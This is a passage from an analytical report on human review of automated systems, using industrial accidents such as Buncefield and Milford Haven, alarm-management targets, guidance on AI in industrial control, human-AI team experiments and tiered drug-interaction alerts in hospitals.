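On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing by pipeline into Tank 912 at Buncefield, a large fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. The tank could hold 6 million litres. The main account of what followed is the Competent Authority's *Buncefield* (2011). The Competent Authority consists of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, and the Environment Agency.

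At 3:05 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck, and the level on the control room screen stopped rising. The tank had three alarms at successively higher levels, but all three used the gauge's reading, so none sounded. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have sounded another alarm and closed the pipeline valves, but it also failed. Petrol started to overflow at 5:37 a.m. and formed a cloud of vapour about 360 metres across. Drivers waiting to load their lorries noticed the cloud and warned staff, who pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 a.m. The alarm started a water pump, which probably produced the spark that ignited the vapour. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. Nobody died, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

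The staff had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the tank overflowing, far more than the 20 minutes that LOPA usually requires. But they relied on alarms to control the filling of tanks, and no alarm sounded. The screen could fully show only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack. The supervisors also seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in one pipeline increased from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour, and they didn't know.

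On paper, the tank had three alarms, an automatic shutdown and an emergency stop button. In LOPA, the three alarms would count as one layer at most, because they relied on the same gauge and the same operator. In this accident they deserve no credit, because the failure of that gauge caused the problem. The stop button appeared on the screen, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. The high-level switch was therefore the only remaining protection.

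Technicians tested the switch by raising a lever to check that the alarm worked, then returning it to horizontal, where a padlock was supposed to hold it. If the lever dropped below horizontal, the switch could not detect a high level. Staff at the contractor that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering, and left it off. Each test could therefore leave the switch disabled. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping, so the switch no longer depends on the padlock.

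The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 times a year. Even if staff noticed 98% of these failures in time, the depot would need the switch about once a year. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. They did not record the failures in the defect log, and the operations manager did not know how frequent they were. The unreliable gauge made the depot more dependent on the switch, which was often out of action, and the Competent Authority criticised the managers for not examining the two problems together.

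The level in a filling tank should rise, so a simple check of the readings could have exposed the stuck gauge. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, the gauging system could raise an alarm if the level did not move as expected. Staff had not set up this function correctly for Tank 912 that night. The Competent Authority mentions a similar alarm only in later versions of the system.

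The Competent Authority repeated a lesson from the inquiry into the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery: overfill protection should be independent of routine monitoring and should not rely on operators responding to alarms.

### Two votes out of three

A false automatic shutdown stops production for no reason, and operators who have seen several may be tempted to disable the system. Adding a second sensor doesn't solve this, because designers still have to decide what the system should do when the two disagree. The redesigned MCAS stops acting when its sensors disagree, which would be dangerous in a system meant to prevent an explosion.

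Many plants use a smaller version of the reactors' two-out-of-four arrangement, with three sensors and a shutdown when any two detect a problem. Suppose that each sensor has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting danger and a 1% chance of missing real danger, and that the sensors fail independently:

| Arrangement | Chance of a false shutdown | Chance of missing real danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
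| Two sensors, either can shut down the plant | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, designers can reduce either needless shutdowns or failures to shut down, but only by nearly doubling the other. Using three sensors reduces both by a factor of more than 30, because one faulty sensor can't cause a shutdown or prevent one.

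Shared failures limit this benefit too. If 5% of each sensor's failures affected all three at once, the chance of a shared failure would be 0.05%, more than the 0.03% chance from independent failures. Three switches like the one at Buncefield would have given little protection if the same technicians had left the padlocks off all of them.

Voting also weakens part of the case for relying on operators. *Proven Approaches* cites operators' ability to recognise false alarms as an advantage, but voting among three sensors can reject many of those alarms automatically, at any hour and within seconds. Operators remain useful when the sensors are right and the problem has an unusual cause.

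### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received far too many alarms, unlike those at Buncefield, who received none. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disrupted several of the refinery's units. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet control valve was shut, although the control system indicated that it was open.

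When the vessel was full, liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the pipes leading to the flare. The pipes could not handle so much liquid, and one of them broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded early that afternoon, injuring 26 people. The company had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control room displays gave them no overview of the process, so they had no easy way to see that liquid was flowing into the vessel but not out. As at Three Mile Island, a misleading valve indication and many other alarms hid a simple imbalance.

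The operators had several hours before the final flood of alarms, and HSE criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Shutdown was a safe option, but people had to decide to use it. A rule requiring shutdown if the operators could not explain the vessel's behaviour within a set time would have made that decision easier.

### Targets for alarm systems

EEMUA, an association of companies that own and use industrial equipment, published its alarm guidance, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and there is now an international version, IEC 62682. The EEMUA guidance is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). The table gives the main targets as summarised in *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) by the IChemE Safety Centre, which Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers set up.

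| Measure, for each operator's console | Target | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of new alarms in 10 minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Largest number in any 10 minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed on for a long time, such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Priorities of the alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure |

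An alarm flood typically begins when more than 10 alarms arrive in 10 minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in 10 minutes. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in 10 minutes. The target of one alarm in 10 minutes gives the operator time to assess the problem, act, and see whether the action worked.

These numbers are informed judgments rather than experimental results. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering reports that they are based largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees. It gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, which is twice the target rate, so a plant can exceed the target without overwhelming its operators.

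Meeting the targets does not guarantee the 1-in-10 credit either, because floods and dangerous faults tend to occur together. Suppose operators miss 5% of important alarms in quiet periods and 80% during floods, and floods take up 1% of the time. If dangerous faults were spread evenly over time, operators would miss about 6% of them. If a fifth of the faults occurred during floods, operators would miss 20%, twice the 10% allowed by the credit. Digital Refining's *Demystifying Alarm Management Standards*, an industry paper, warns that some plants assume unrealistic failure rates for operators even though their alarm rates exceed the manageable limit. The IChemE Safety Centre observes that most alarm systems fail during plant upsets, when operators need them most.

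There is little public evidence on how many plants meet the targets. In a thesis at the University of Southern Queensland, Guy compared alarm data with the standards and found that high-priority alarms averaged 25–30% of all alarms instead of the recommended 5%, which makes the label much less useful for deciding what to deal with first. In another thesis there, Snelgar studied a site that had never managed its alarms and estimated that fixing the worst ones could reduce the alarm rate by 40%. Both theses suggest that plants can have large alarm problems that are simple to fix, but they cover too few sites to show what share of the industry complies.

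### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) states that large language models can be unreliable and invent information, so they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

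CISA and its partners are more open to AI that gives advice. For example, a model might predict when a generator will need maintenance, and engineers could review its recommendation through their normal procedure for changes. For AI that controls equipment directly, the agencies advise limiting what it can do without a person in the loop. Because a problem can grow before operators notice it, they also recommend points at which a person must step in, triggered by safety thresholds or readings from other sensors, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

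The agencies also warn that false alarms from AI could distract operators, and that relying on AI could erode the skills people need when it fails. They advise training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The guidance is voluntary and includes no estimate of how much keeping a person in the loop reduces risk.

LOPA offers a way to make that estimate. An operator who approves an AI's changes should get no more than the usual single credit, and only if the conditions for it hold. If the AI supplies both the proposed change and the only data for judging it, the operator is not independent and should get none. An AI that adjusted one setting every minute would also need 60 approvals an hour, ten times the target rate for alarms. It would be more practical to let the AI make adjustments within fixed limits and to keep the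 automatic shutdown and its sensors entirely separate from it.

In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlined plans for more detailed guidance on critical infrastructure from NIST, the US standards agency. The guidance would cover the need for predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation, and AI systems that lose performance gradually instead of failing suddenly. The paper was a concept note that invited comments and set no requirements.

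In Britain, HSE applies existing safety law to AI, and that law sets the same goals whatever the technology. Companies must assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety at work and reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE planned to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. HSE researchers have collected 247 examples of AI use across 14 sectors, according to Chambers. In March 2026, HSE's *Health and safety updates* (2026) invited engineers and safety professionals to answer a survey on how they use AI in safety-critical decisions. The survey is part of a project on whether handing mental work to AI affects human performance in hazardous industries.

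## What the cases share, and how hospitals differ

The cases from aviation, finance and industry differ in how much time there is to act. An F-16 about to hit the ground leaves less than a second, while a bank investigator can spend weeks on a suspicious transfer. The cases also differ in whether stopping is safe, who or what acts by default, and whether the reviewer has separate information.

| Case | Time budget | Safe state? | Who acts by default | Alert load | Is the reviewer independent? | Result |
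| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCAS advisories | About 35 seconds | No | The crew | One in about 6,600 flight hours | Partly: pilots sometimes see the other aircraft | 55% of responses correct after 8 seconds |
| Auto GCAS | Under 1 second | No | The machine | Few needless pull-ups | No time for review | 13 pilots saved |
| MCAS | Seconds | No | The machine | Several alarms at once | No: one fault caused both the dive and the distracting alarms | 346 deaths |
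| Citigroup share basket | Minutes | Yes | The machine, once the trader approves | 711 warnings in one pop-up | No: the trader's check and the warning needed the same missing price | $48 million lost |
| Revlon payment | Until the money left the bank | Yes | People, after three approvals | One vague warning | No: all three shared a misunderstanding | About $900 million sent |
| Knight Capital | Minutes | Yes | The machine | 97 unread e-mails | Partly: staff saw positions but not limits | Over $460 million lost |
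| US market-wide halts | Seconds to minutes | Yes | The machine | Four halts in March 2020 | No review of each halt | Calmer trading, cause uncertain |
| US car loans | Not critical | Yes | Software or a person, at random | None | No review | Software's loans 10.2% more profitable |
| Zhejiang business loans | Not critical | Yes | The loan officer | None | Partly: officers gather their own facts | Estimated gain of 0.2% of the amount lent |
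| US Bank alerts | Weeks | No: the money has usually moved | Transactions go through | One tool capped at 500 a month | Partly: investigators saw only what the software selected | 2,121 late reports |
| Three Mile Island | About two hours | Only with cooling | The machine, until operators cut the flow | Over 100 alarms in minutes | No: a valve light misled the crew | Half the core melted |
| Spain's grid | 57 seconds at the end | No | People for shunt reactors, machines for disconnection | Not reported | No: operators could not see the voltage that tripped the first transformer | Blackout for over 50 million people |
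| Buncefield | 2.5 hours | Yes | Staff, if an alarm sounded | No alarms | No: the screen and three alarms used one gauge | Over 40 injured |
| Milford Haven | Several hours | Yes | Operators | 275 alarms in 11 minutes | No: a valve reading misled them | 26 injured |

In five of the failures, people had minutes or hours in which they could have stopped safely. At Citigroup, in the Revlon payment and at Buncefield, the people in charge did not know anything was wrong. At Knight and Milford Haven, they knew but tried to keep the system running. The first group needed a separate measurement of what was happening, and the second needed a rule that forced a stop.

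### Six lessons for designing tiers

1. Work out the time budget before assigning a reviewer. Auto GCAS and the last minute of Spain's blackout both required action faster than people could manage. People can still help earlier, and Spain's operators had about two hours of warning signs.
2. Keep warnings few enough to read. Citigroup's pop-up and the alarms at Milford Haven were useless because there were so many. Rarity alone is not enough, since pilots seldom receive TCAS advisories and still respond badly to nearly half of them.
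3. Use hard blocks for the worst errors, if those errors look nothing like ordinary actions. Citigroup's New York desk had such a limit and its London desk did not. The block also needs a working measurement, which the high-level switch at Buncefield failed to provide.
4. Give a second reviewer different information. Three people approved the Revlon payment using the same wrong rule, and the bank found the mistake when staff compared its accounts.
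5. Set alert thresholds by testing what falls below them, and then work out how many staff that requires. US Bank did the reverse. Its cap on alerts made the workload look manageable and hid the shortage of investigators.
6. Settle in advance whose instruction takes precedence. The crews at Überlingen had contradictory rules about this.

The sixth lesson also applies to who has the controls. Crootof and colleagues describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The captain had switched an error-prone navigation system to manual, not knowing that this removed safeguards and let crew members accidentally transfer steering between stations. A notice showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither helmsman spotted the mix-up.

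The evidence is strongest for the first of these lessons, because researchers have measured how long pilots and plant operators take to respond. The evidence for the fifth comes mainly from one bank, although that bank's own tests showed clearly what it was missing.

### Where the cases conflict

An automatic stop is safe only if the rest of the system can do without the part that stops. Knight should have disconnected its router at once, but in Spain each power plant that disconnected to protect itself made the blackout more likely.

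The cases also support different conclusions about overrides. Three Mile Island is a reason to prevent operators from switching off a safeguard, while the crashes in which MCAS acted on an unreliable signal are a reason to make switching one off easy.

The most important conflict in the evidence is over whether people or machines should handle complex cases. Human underwriters did worst relative to the machine on complex car loans, but suppliers with more discretion improved their lending to little-known companies. Nuclear regulators split the task by time, leaving the first half-hour to machines and relying on operators after that for problems the designers did not foresee.

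### What experiments with AI add

Experiments on people working with AI help explain the conflict over complex cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, so 0.5 means two averages differed by half the usual spread of scores.

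People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns. The AI was right 73% of the time in each task:

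| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images, so h was at least 63%. In the hotel review task, they reversed more of the AI's correct answers than they corrected errors. If they corrected a fifth of its errors, they must also have reversed about 13% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this.

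The pattern has held with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for studies and extract the data, producing 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

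In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are therefore good evidence against having people review everything when the AI is better at the task, but much weaker evidence against sending people a few selected cases. They also measure average performance, so they could miss the value of a reviewer who makes small mistakes but prevents a rare disaster.

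The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. That favours dividing the work, though other features of those experiments might explain the results. As in lending, hard cases of a given kind should go to a person only if people handle them better than the machine does. An organisation has to repeat that comparison as the machine improves.

### Should human involvement rise with severity?

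A common proposal is to involve people more as the possible harm grows. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, set this out as a risk matrix. One scale is how much the AI's output influences the decision. The other is the consequence of a wrong decision, which takes into account how severe and how probable the harm is and whether anyone would detect the error first. The combined rating determines the form of oversight:

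| Risk | Human involvement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | A person makes the decision and the AI only advises | Bank loans |
| Medium to medium-high | A person approves the AI's output before anyone acts on it | Predicting which students may drop out |
| Low to medium | The AI acts and a person supervises | Scheduling patients' appointments |

There is a good argument for this, because catching an error is more valuable when its severity, L in the review rule, is higher. Kandikatla and Radeljić also want people involved for accountability and fairness. In their loan example, an officer can allow for a recent job change or temporary hardship, which resembles the missing information that made discretion useful in the supplier experiment. The car lender's higher profits under automation don't show whether its lending was fair.

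But the matrix leaves out how much time the reviewer has and how skilled they are, which leads to a dangerous recommendation for vehicles. Kandikatla and Radeljić would let an autonomous vehicle handle everyday navigation but require human confirmation, or full human authority, for "safety-critical maneuvers such as collision avoidance".

A car is travelling at 100 km/h with an obstacle 50 metres ahead. If it immediately brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in about 48 metres. If it first waits 1.5 seconds for the driver to confirm, it covers 42 metres before it starts to slow down and hits the obstacle at about 91 km/h.

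The flight evidence supports the same conclusion. Auto GCAS acts when too little time remains for a pilot to begin a recovery, and simulations of TCAS suggest that automatic responses would remove most of the remaining collision risk. Sometimes nobody can confirm the action. Popular Science reports two 2020 incidents in which F-16 pilots had lost consciousness when Auto GCAS took over, about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

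Kandikatla and Radeljić accept that review can delay urgent decisions, and they use collision avoidance only as a brief example. But the problem affects the whole approach. In machines that move, the most severe dangers often develop fastest, so a rule based on severity alone requires human review when people are least able to intervene.

It would be better to ask first whether a person can respond in time, then whether that person catches enough errors, and only then how much review the severity justifies. If there is no time to respond, people can still set the system's limits, decide when to use it and investigate afterwards. Kandikatla and Radeljić's idea of human command includes the power to pause an AI that proves biased, and that power would also work for automatic braking.

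### What accident reports leave out

The table covers only accidents, so it leaves out successes such as a flight on which the crew corrected the autopilot and landed normally. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) note in NASA's *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, and that people have used this figure to argue for a much smaller role for pilots. The researchers object that the figure comes from a small, unrepresentative sample, with no data on what pilots do to make ordinary flights succeed.

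ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from a pilots' union, estimates how many times pilots intervene for every accident. Safety audits suggest that pilots manage aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights, and from 2007 to 2016 there were about 629,000 successful jet flights for every accident. Together, these figures imply about 126,000 interventions per accident. If human error contributes to 80% of accidents, there are about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error, which is the figure the union gives.

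The accident record omits many malfunctions, but their number does not show how many crashes pilots prevented, because many may have been harmless. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, a simulator study by NASA and the FAA, notes that there is little or no data on how many accidents crews prevent.

Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, warns against relying on successes. A long run without losses makes people think that the risk has fallen when it may not have changed, and their overconfidence can lead to an accident. This is a good reason not to treat an uneventful year as proof of safety, but an organisation still has to count the errors that reviewers catch to estimate h.

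Hospital investigations also tend to focus on what individuals did, and often rely only on staff interviews and documents, according to *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* A third of the recommendations in that study concerned reviewing policies or educating staff. Investigators who have only interviews and documents may never discover that two safeguards shared a fault. Recordings and physical tests revealed such faults in several of the industrial cases.

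### Is a hospital like an aircraft?

Medicine has already borrowed checklists, simulation and incident reporting from aviation. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2026), in *Flight rules for clinical AI*, want it to borrow more. They are doctors and members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, and they make five proposals:

- Test clinicians regularly without AI, and require a minimum amount of unaided practice.
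- Teach basic clinical skills before giving trainees access to AI.
- Define what clinicians need to know about AI.
- Run simulations in which the AI fails.
- Make sure that clinicians understand a system well enough to know when to stop using it.

The first proposal responds to early evidence of lost skill. Ong and colleagues cite an observational study of endoscopists who regularly used AI to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. When the endoscopists worked without the AI, their detection rate was 6 percentage points lower than before they started using it. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to the drop.

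Others think the comparison with aviation has gone too far. Rogers (2011), an anaesthetist and flying instructor, argues in *Have we gone too far in translating ideas from aviation to patient safety?* that pilots fly standard aircraft and rarely have to diagnose a fault, while patients and diseases vary. Cristancho (2024), in *Why It's Time to Reawaken Our Debates on the Aviation Analogy*, adds that doctors and nurses have overlapping roles. The physicians and nurses whom Cristancho's team interviewed about the Covid-19 pandemic said that coping had depended on stepping away from checklists. Those interviews are about an extreme crisis, so they are weak evidence against checklists in routine care.

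Leveson argues that aviation's approach to safety can work in health care. Anaesthesia supports this view, having used safety engineering to reduce many common hazards. Many of aviation's most effective safety improvements changed the social and organisational parts of its system, whereas Leveson describes health care's efforts as mostly piecemeal.

Part of this dispute comes from treating hospitals as a single kind of workplace. Vincent and Amalberti (2016) describe three approaches to risk in *Safer Healthcare*. Civil aviation avoids risk, as when European authorities grounded all flights after a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010. Firefighters manage it through prepared teams, and deep-sea fishing crews accept it and depend on individual skill. Health care includes all three approaches. Blood transfusion can follow strict rules, as aviation does, while planned surgery relies on prepared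 teams and trauma care depends heavily on expert judgment. Hard blocks and fixed thresholds should therefore transfer best to work like transfusion.

### What changes for the six lessons

Hard blocks are more difficult to set in hospitals because patients vary. A $444 billion share order is wrong for any client, but a drug dose that would harm one patient may be right for another. A limit loose enough to allow every patient's correct dose would miss many dangerous errors.

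Clinicians also often have no safe state to fall back on. Rogers points out that pilots don't fly if the weather or equipment is below standard, while doctors may have to operate on a patient who is already dying. Delaying treatment can do as much harm as giving the wrong treatment. Other clinical tasks, such as reading a routine scan, can wait, so designers need to work out how long each task can wait instead of choosing one rule for the whole hospital.

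When treatment must be adjusted quickly, automatic action can make sense even with staff present. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, a 2026 paper based on computer, laboratory and animal models, proposes that a machine continuously adjust treatment for critically ill patients while staff watch and can take over. Clear displays would show whether the system was working normally, and specific alerts would report unexpected pressures or doses, giving clinicians the information that the 737 MAX crews lacked.

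Medical outcomes arrive late, if at all. A missed adenoma may become a cancer years later. Patients may also die despite perfect care. Suppose a unit treats 1,000 patients a year and 10% die of their illness. Chance commonly raises or lowers the number of deaths by about ten, so five extra deaths caused by a faulty system would not stand out. Hospitals therefore find it harder than lenders to measure h or to test what falls below an alert threshold.

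Simulators could help, but medicine uses them less than aviation does. Ong and colleagues report that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, whereas drills for surgical emergencies are often ad hoc. They suggest unannounced breaks from AI to check whether clinicians can work safely without it, and monitoring how often clinicians agree with it. A high agreement rate could mean either that the AI is right or that nobody is checking it. Testing clinicians on old cases with known answers, including some that the AI gets wrong, would show which explanation is correct without putting a patient at risk.

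Responsibility is harder to assign in a hospital than in a cockpit. Two pilots have defined roles, and one reads out a checklist while the other answers. Rogers writes that in operating theatres the person reading often answers too, which removes the independent check. A hospital also has to decide who takes precedence among doctors, nurses, pharmacists and software, and the patient can refuse what they recommend. Ong and colleagues note that health care's safety governance may be more fragmented and less well funded than aviation's. They argue that developers and hospitals must share responsibility for AI with clinicians.

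Older flight automation mostly has stated operating limits. For example, pilots may not use an automatic landing system above its maximum crosswind. Ong and colleagues consider it an open question whether engineers can set comparable limits for generative AI such as large language models. Without such limits, a hospital cannot rely on a model to identify which cases belong in a higher tier of review.

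Hospitals have one advantage over airlines. A pilot may go eight years without a TCAS advisory, while a radiologist reads many similar scans every day. This volume gives clinicians regular practice and gives researchers enough cases to compare different amounts of human review in randomised trials.

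## Drug-safety alerts: the same design choices in prescribing

Prescribing software has sorted its warnings into tiers since at least 2004. When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, the software checks the order and may warn the doctor or refuse to continue. In most of the earlier cases a person reviewed the machine's work instead, but the designers of prescribing software still have to decide how many warnings to show and which ones nobody can override. They also have to consider that refusing an order can leave a patient untreated, a kind of problem that trading firms mostly avoid.

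### How an interaction alert works

Two drugs interact when one changes the effects of the other, for example by slowing its removal from the body. Prescribing software holds a list of interacting pairs and checks each new order against the patient's other drugs. If it finds a match, it displays an alert about the possible harm. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert often recommends monitoring the patient, changing a dose or stopping a drug.

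Experts agree on the most and least dangerous pairs but not on many of those in between, and commercial lists differ widely. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wrote its own list. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, describe the three tiers that its outpatient clinics used until 2015:

| Tier | What the prescriber saw | Example |
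| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, most severe | A red box; the prescriber had to drop one of the drugs | Phenelzine (an antidepressant) with dextroamphetamine (a stimulant), which can cause a dangerous rise in blood pressure |
| 2, medium | A yellow box; the prescriber had to give a reason to continue | Warfarin (which prevents blood clots) with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause bleeding |
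| 3, least severe | A line of text on the ordering screen; no response needed | Warfarin with simvastatin (which lowers cholesterol) |

The first tier is a hard block, known in medicine as a hard stop. In the second tier, one accepted reason for continuing was "Will monitor as recommended". A doctor who prescribed both drugs and ordered extra blood tests therefore overrode the alert while following its advice, so override rates exaggerate how often doctors ignore warnings.

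### How many overrides are mistakes?

*Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, a 2026 paper, counted 850,672 medication alerts of all kinds in 2023. The pharmacists, doctors and other hospital staff who received them overrode 98%.

Someone has to read the patients' charts to find out how many overrides were mistakes. *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a 2020 study of more than 16,000 interaction alerts. Prescribers overrode nearly 96% of them, and chart reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. For the most dangerous drug pairs, prescribers overrode 87% of alerts, and reviewers judged one of the 193 overrides (0.5%) appropriate.

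At the overall rates, prescribers would accept about 4 of every 100 alerts and override 96, including about 52 that should have changed the order. Even if all 4 acceptances were correct, prescribers would act on only about 7% of the alerts that should have changed the order.

Elsewhere, most overrides seem sensible. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant. The paper also cites earlier research in which up to 84% of overrides were appropriate.

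These results probably differ so much because the alerts do. Where most alerts are unhelpful, doctors may dismiss the dangerous ones out of habit.

### Two hospitals, one with tiers

Sorting alerts by severity is meant to prevent that habit. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared 71,350 alerts at two academic hospitals over a year from February 2004. Both hospitals used the same service to detect interactions, but only one displayed alerts according to severity, with a hard stop for the worst.

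At the hospital with tiers, prescribers accepted 100% of the most severe alerts because they could not override them. At the other hospital, they accepted 34%. The moderately severe alerts are more informative, since prescribers could override these at both hospitals. They accepted 29% at the hospital with tiers and 10% at the other. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide on these results, suggests that prescribers at the hospital with tiers were less tired of alerts because fewer alerts interrupted their work.

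However, hospitals also differ in their staff, patients and prescribing habits. The large number of alerts makes chance an unlikely explanation, but doctors at the hospital with tiers may have been more willing to take advice. With only one hospital of each kind, the study could not separate the effect of the tiers from that of such differences. It also measured whether prescribers complied, not whether patients came to less harm.

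### A hospital that lost its tiers

Brigham and Women's provides a comparison within one hospital. On 31 May 2015 it replaced its own software with a version of Epic, a commercial record system, and adopted a much longer commercial list of interactions. Every interaction alert now interrupted the prescriber, who could override any of them without giving a reason. Only colour, an icon and a label distinguished the tiers. The number of interrupting interaction alerts rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders, and acceptance collapsed:

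| Period | Most severe alerts accepted | Medium alerts accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last six months of the old software | 100% (hard stop) | 29.3% |
| First six months of the new software | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Six months before the hospital hid the least severe alerts | 9.1% | 6.9% |
| Six months after | 12.7% | 9.2% |

The longer list must explain part of the fall, since it contained more pairs that doctors could reasonably ignore. But acceptance also fell when the pair was the same. For citalopram (an antidepressant) with omeprazole (a treatment for stomach acid), it fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

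The new software also changed when and how alerts appeared. The old version showed an alert as soon as the doctor chose a drug, and required a separate response to each one. The new version waited until the doctor was ready to sign, after more work had gone into the order. It then showed all the alerts together, and the doctor could override all of them with one click, much as at Citigroup.

In March 2016 the hospital hid the least severe alerts unless a prescriber asked to see them. This halved the number of interaction alerts but raised acceptance only slightly. Wright and colleagues concluded that alert fatigue was real but that other changes, especially the loss of distinct tiers, probably mattered more.

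This was a weaker test of alert fatigue than it sounds, because prescribers still got warnings about allergies, doses and other problems. With those included, alerts fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. Wright and colleagues also cite figures from Paterno and colleagues in support of tiers, but they describe a difference between two hospitals as a change over time. Their own comparison avoids the main weakness of the two-hospital study, but so much changed at once that it cannot show how much the tiers contributed.

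### The warfarin trial

Warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole seemed ideal for a hard stop. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania considered it one of the very few interactions that research had shown to matter, according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a "nearly hard stop" in a randomised trial at two academic hospitals in Philadelphia.

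The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist called to raise concerns about the order, as was normal practice. In the other, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts with the nearly hard stop (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

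After six months, the university's research review board ended the trial because four patients in the hard-stop group had not received a drug when they needed it. *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams* (2010), a physician's blog post drawing on the paper, reports that one patient waited three days for the antibiotic, which infectious disease specialists had recommended, and another never received it. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had originally rejected the trial because it thought the hard stop was so obviously better that using the pharmacist's call as a control would be unethical.

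The trial's measure of success did not separate good changes from bad ones, so abandoning a drug the patient needed counted as a success. The trial also did not measure whether fewer patients bled.

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have led to the desired response, instead of 111. The hard stop therefore changed about 85 more orders, with one treatment delay for roughly every 21 of them. If one in 50 of those changes prevented a serious bleed, the hard stop would have prevented fewer than two bleeds and caused four delays. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the delays are.

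A patient whose warfarin order is blocked remains at risk of a clot, and an infection can get worse without an antibiotic. Blocking the order does not put these patients in a safe state, so the loss from a wrong block (G in the review rule) can be large.

The delays occurred even though clinicians could bypass the block and did so after 83 of the 194 alerts. A deliberately awkward bypass can therefore still leave patients without treatment.

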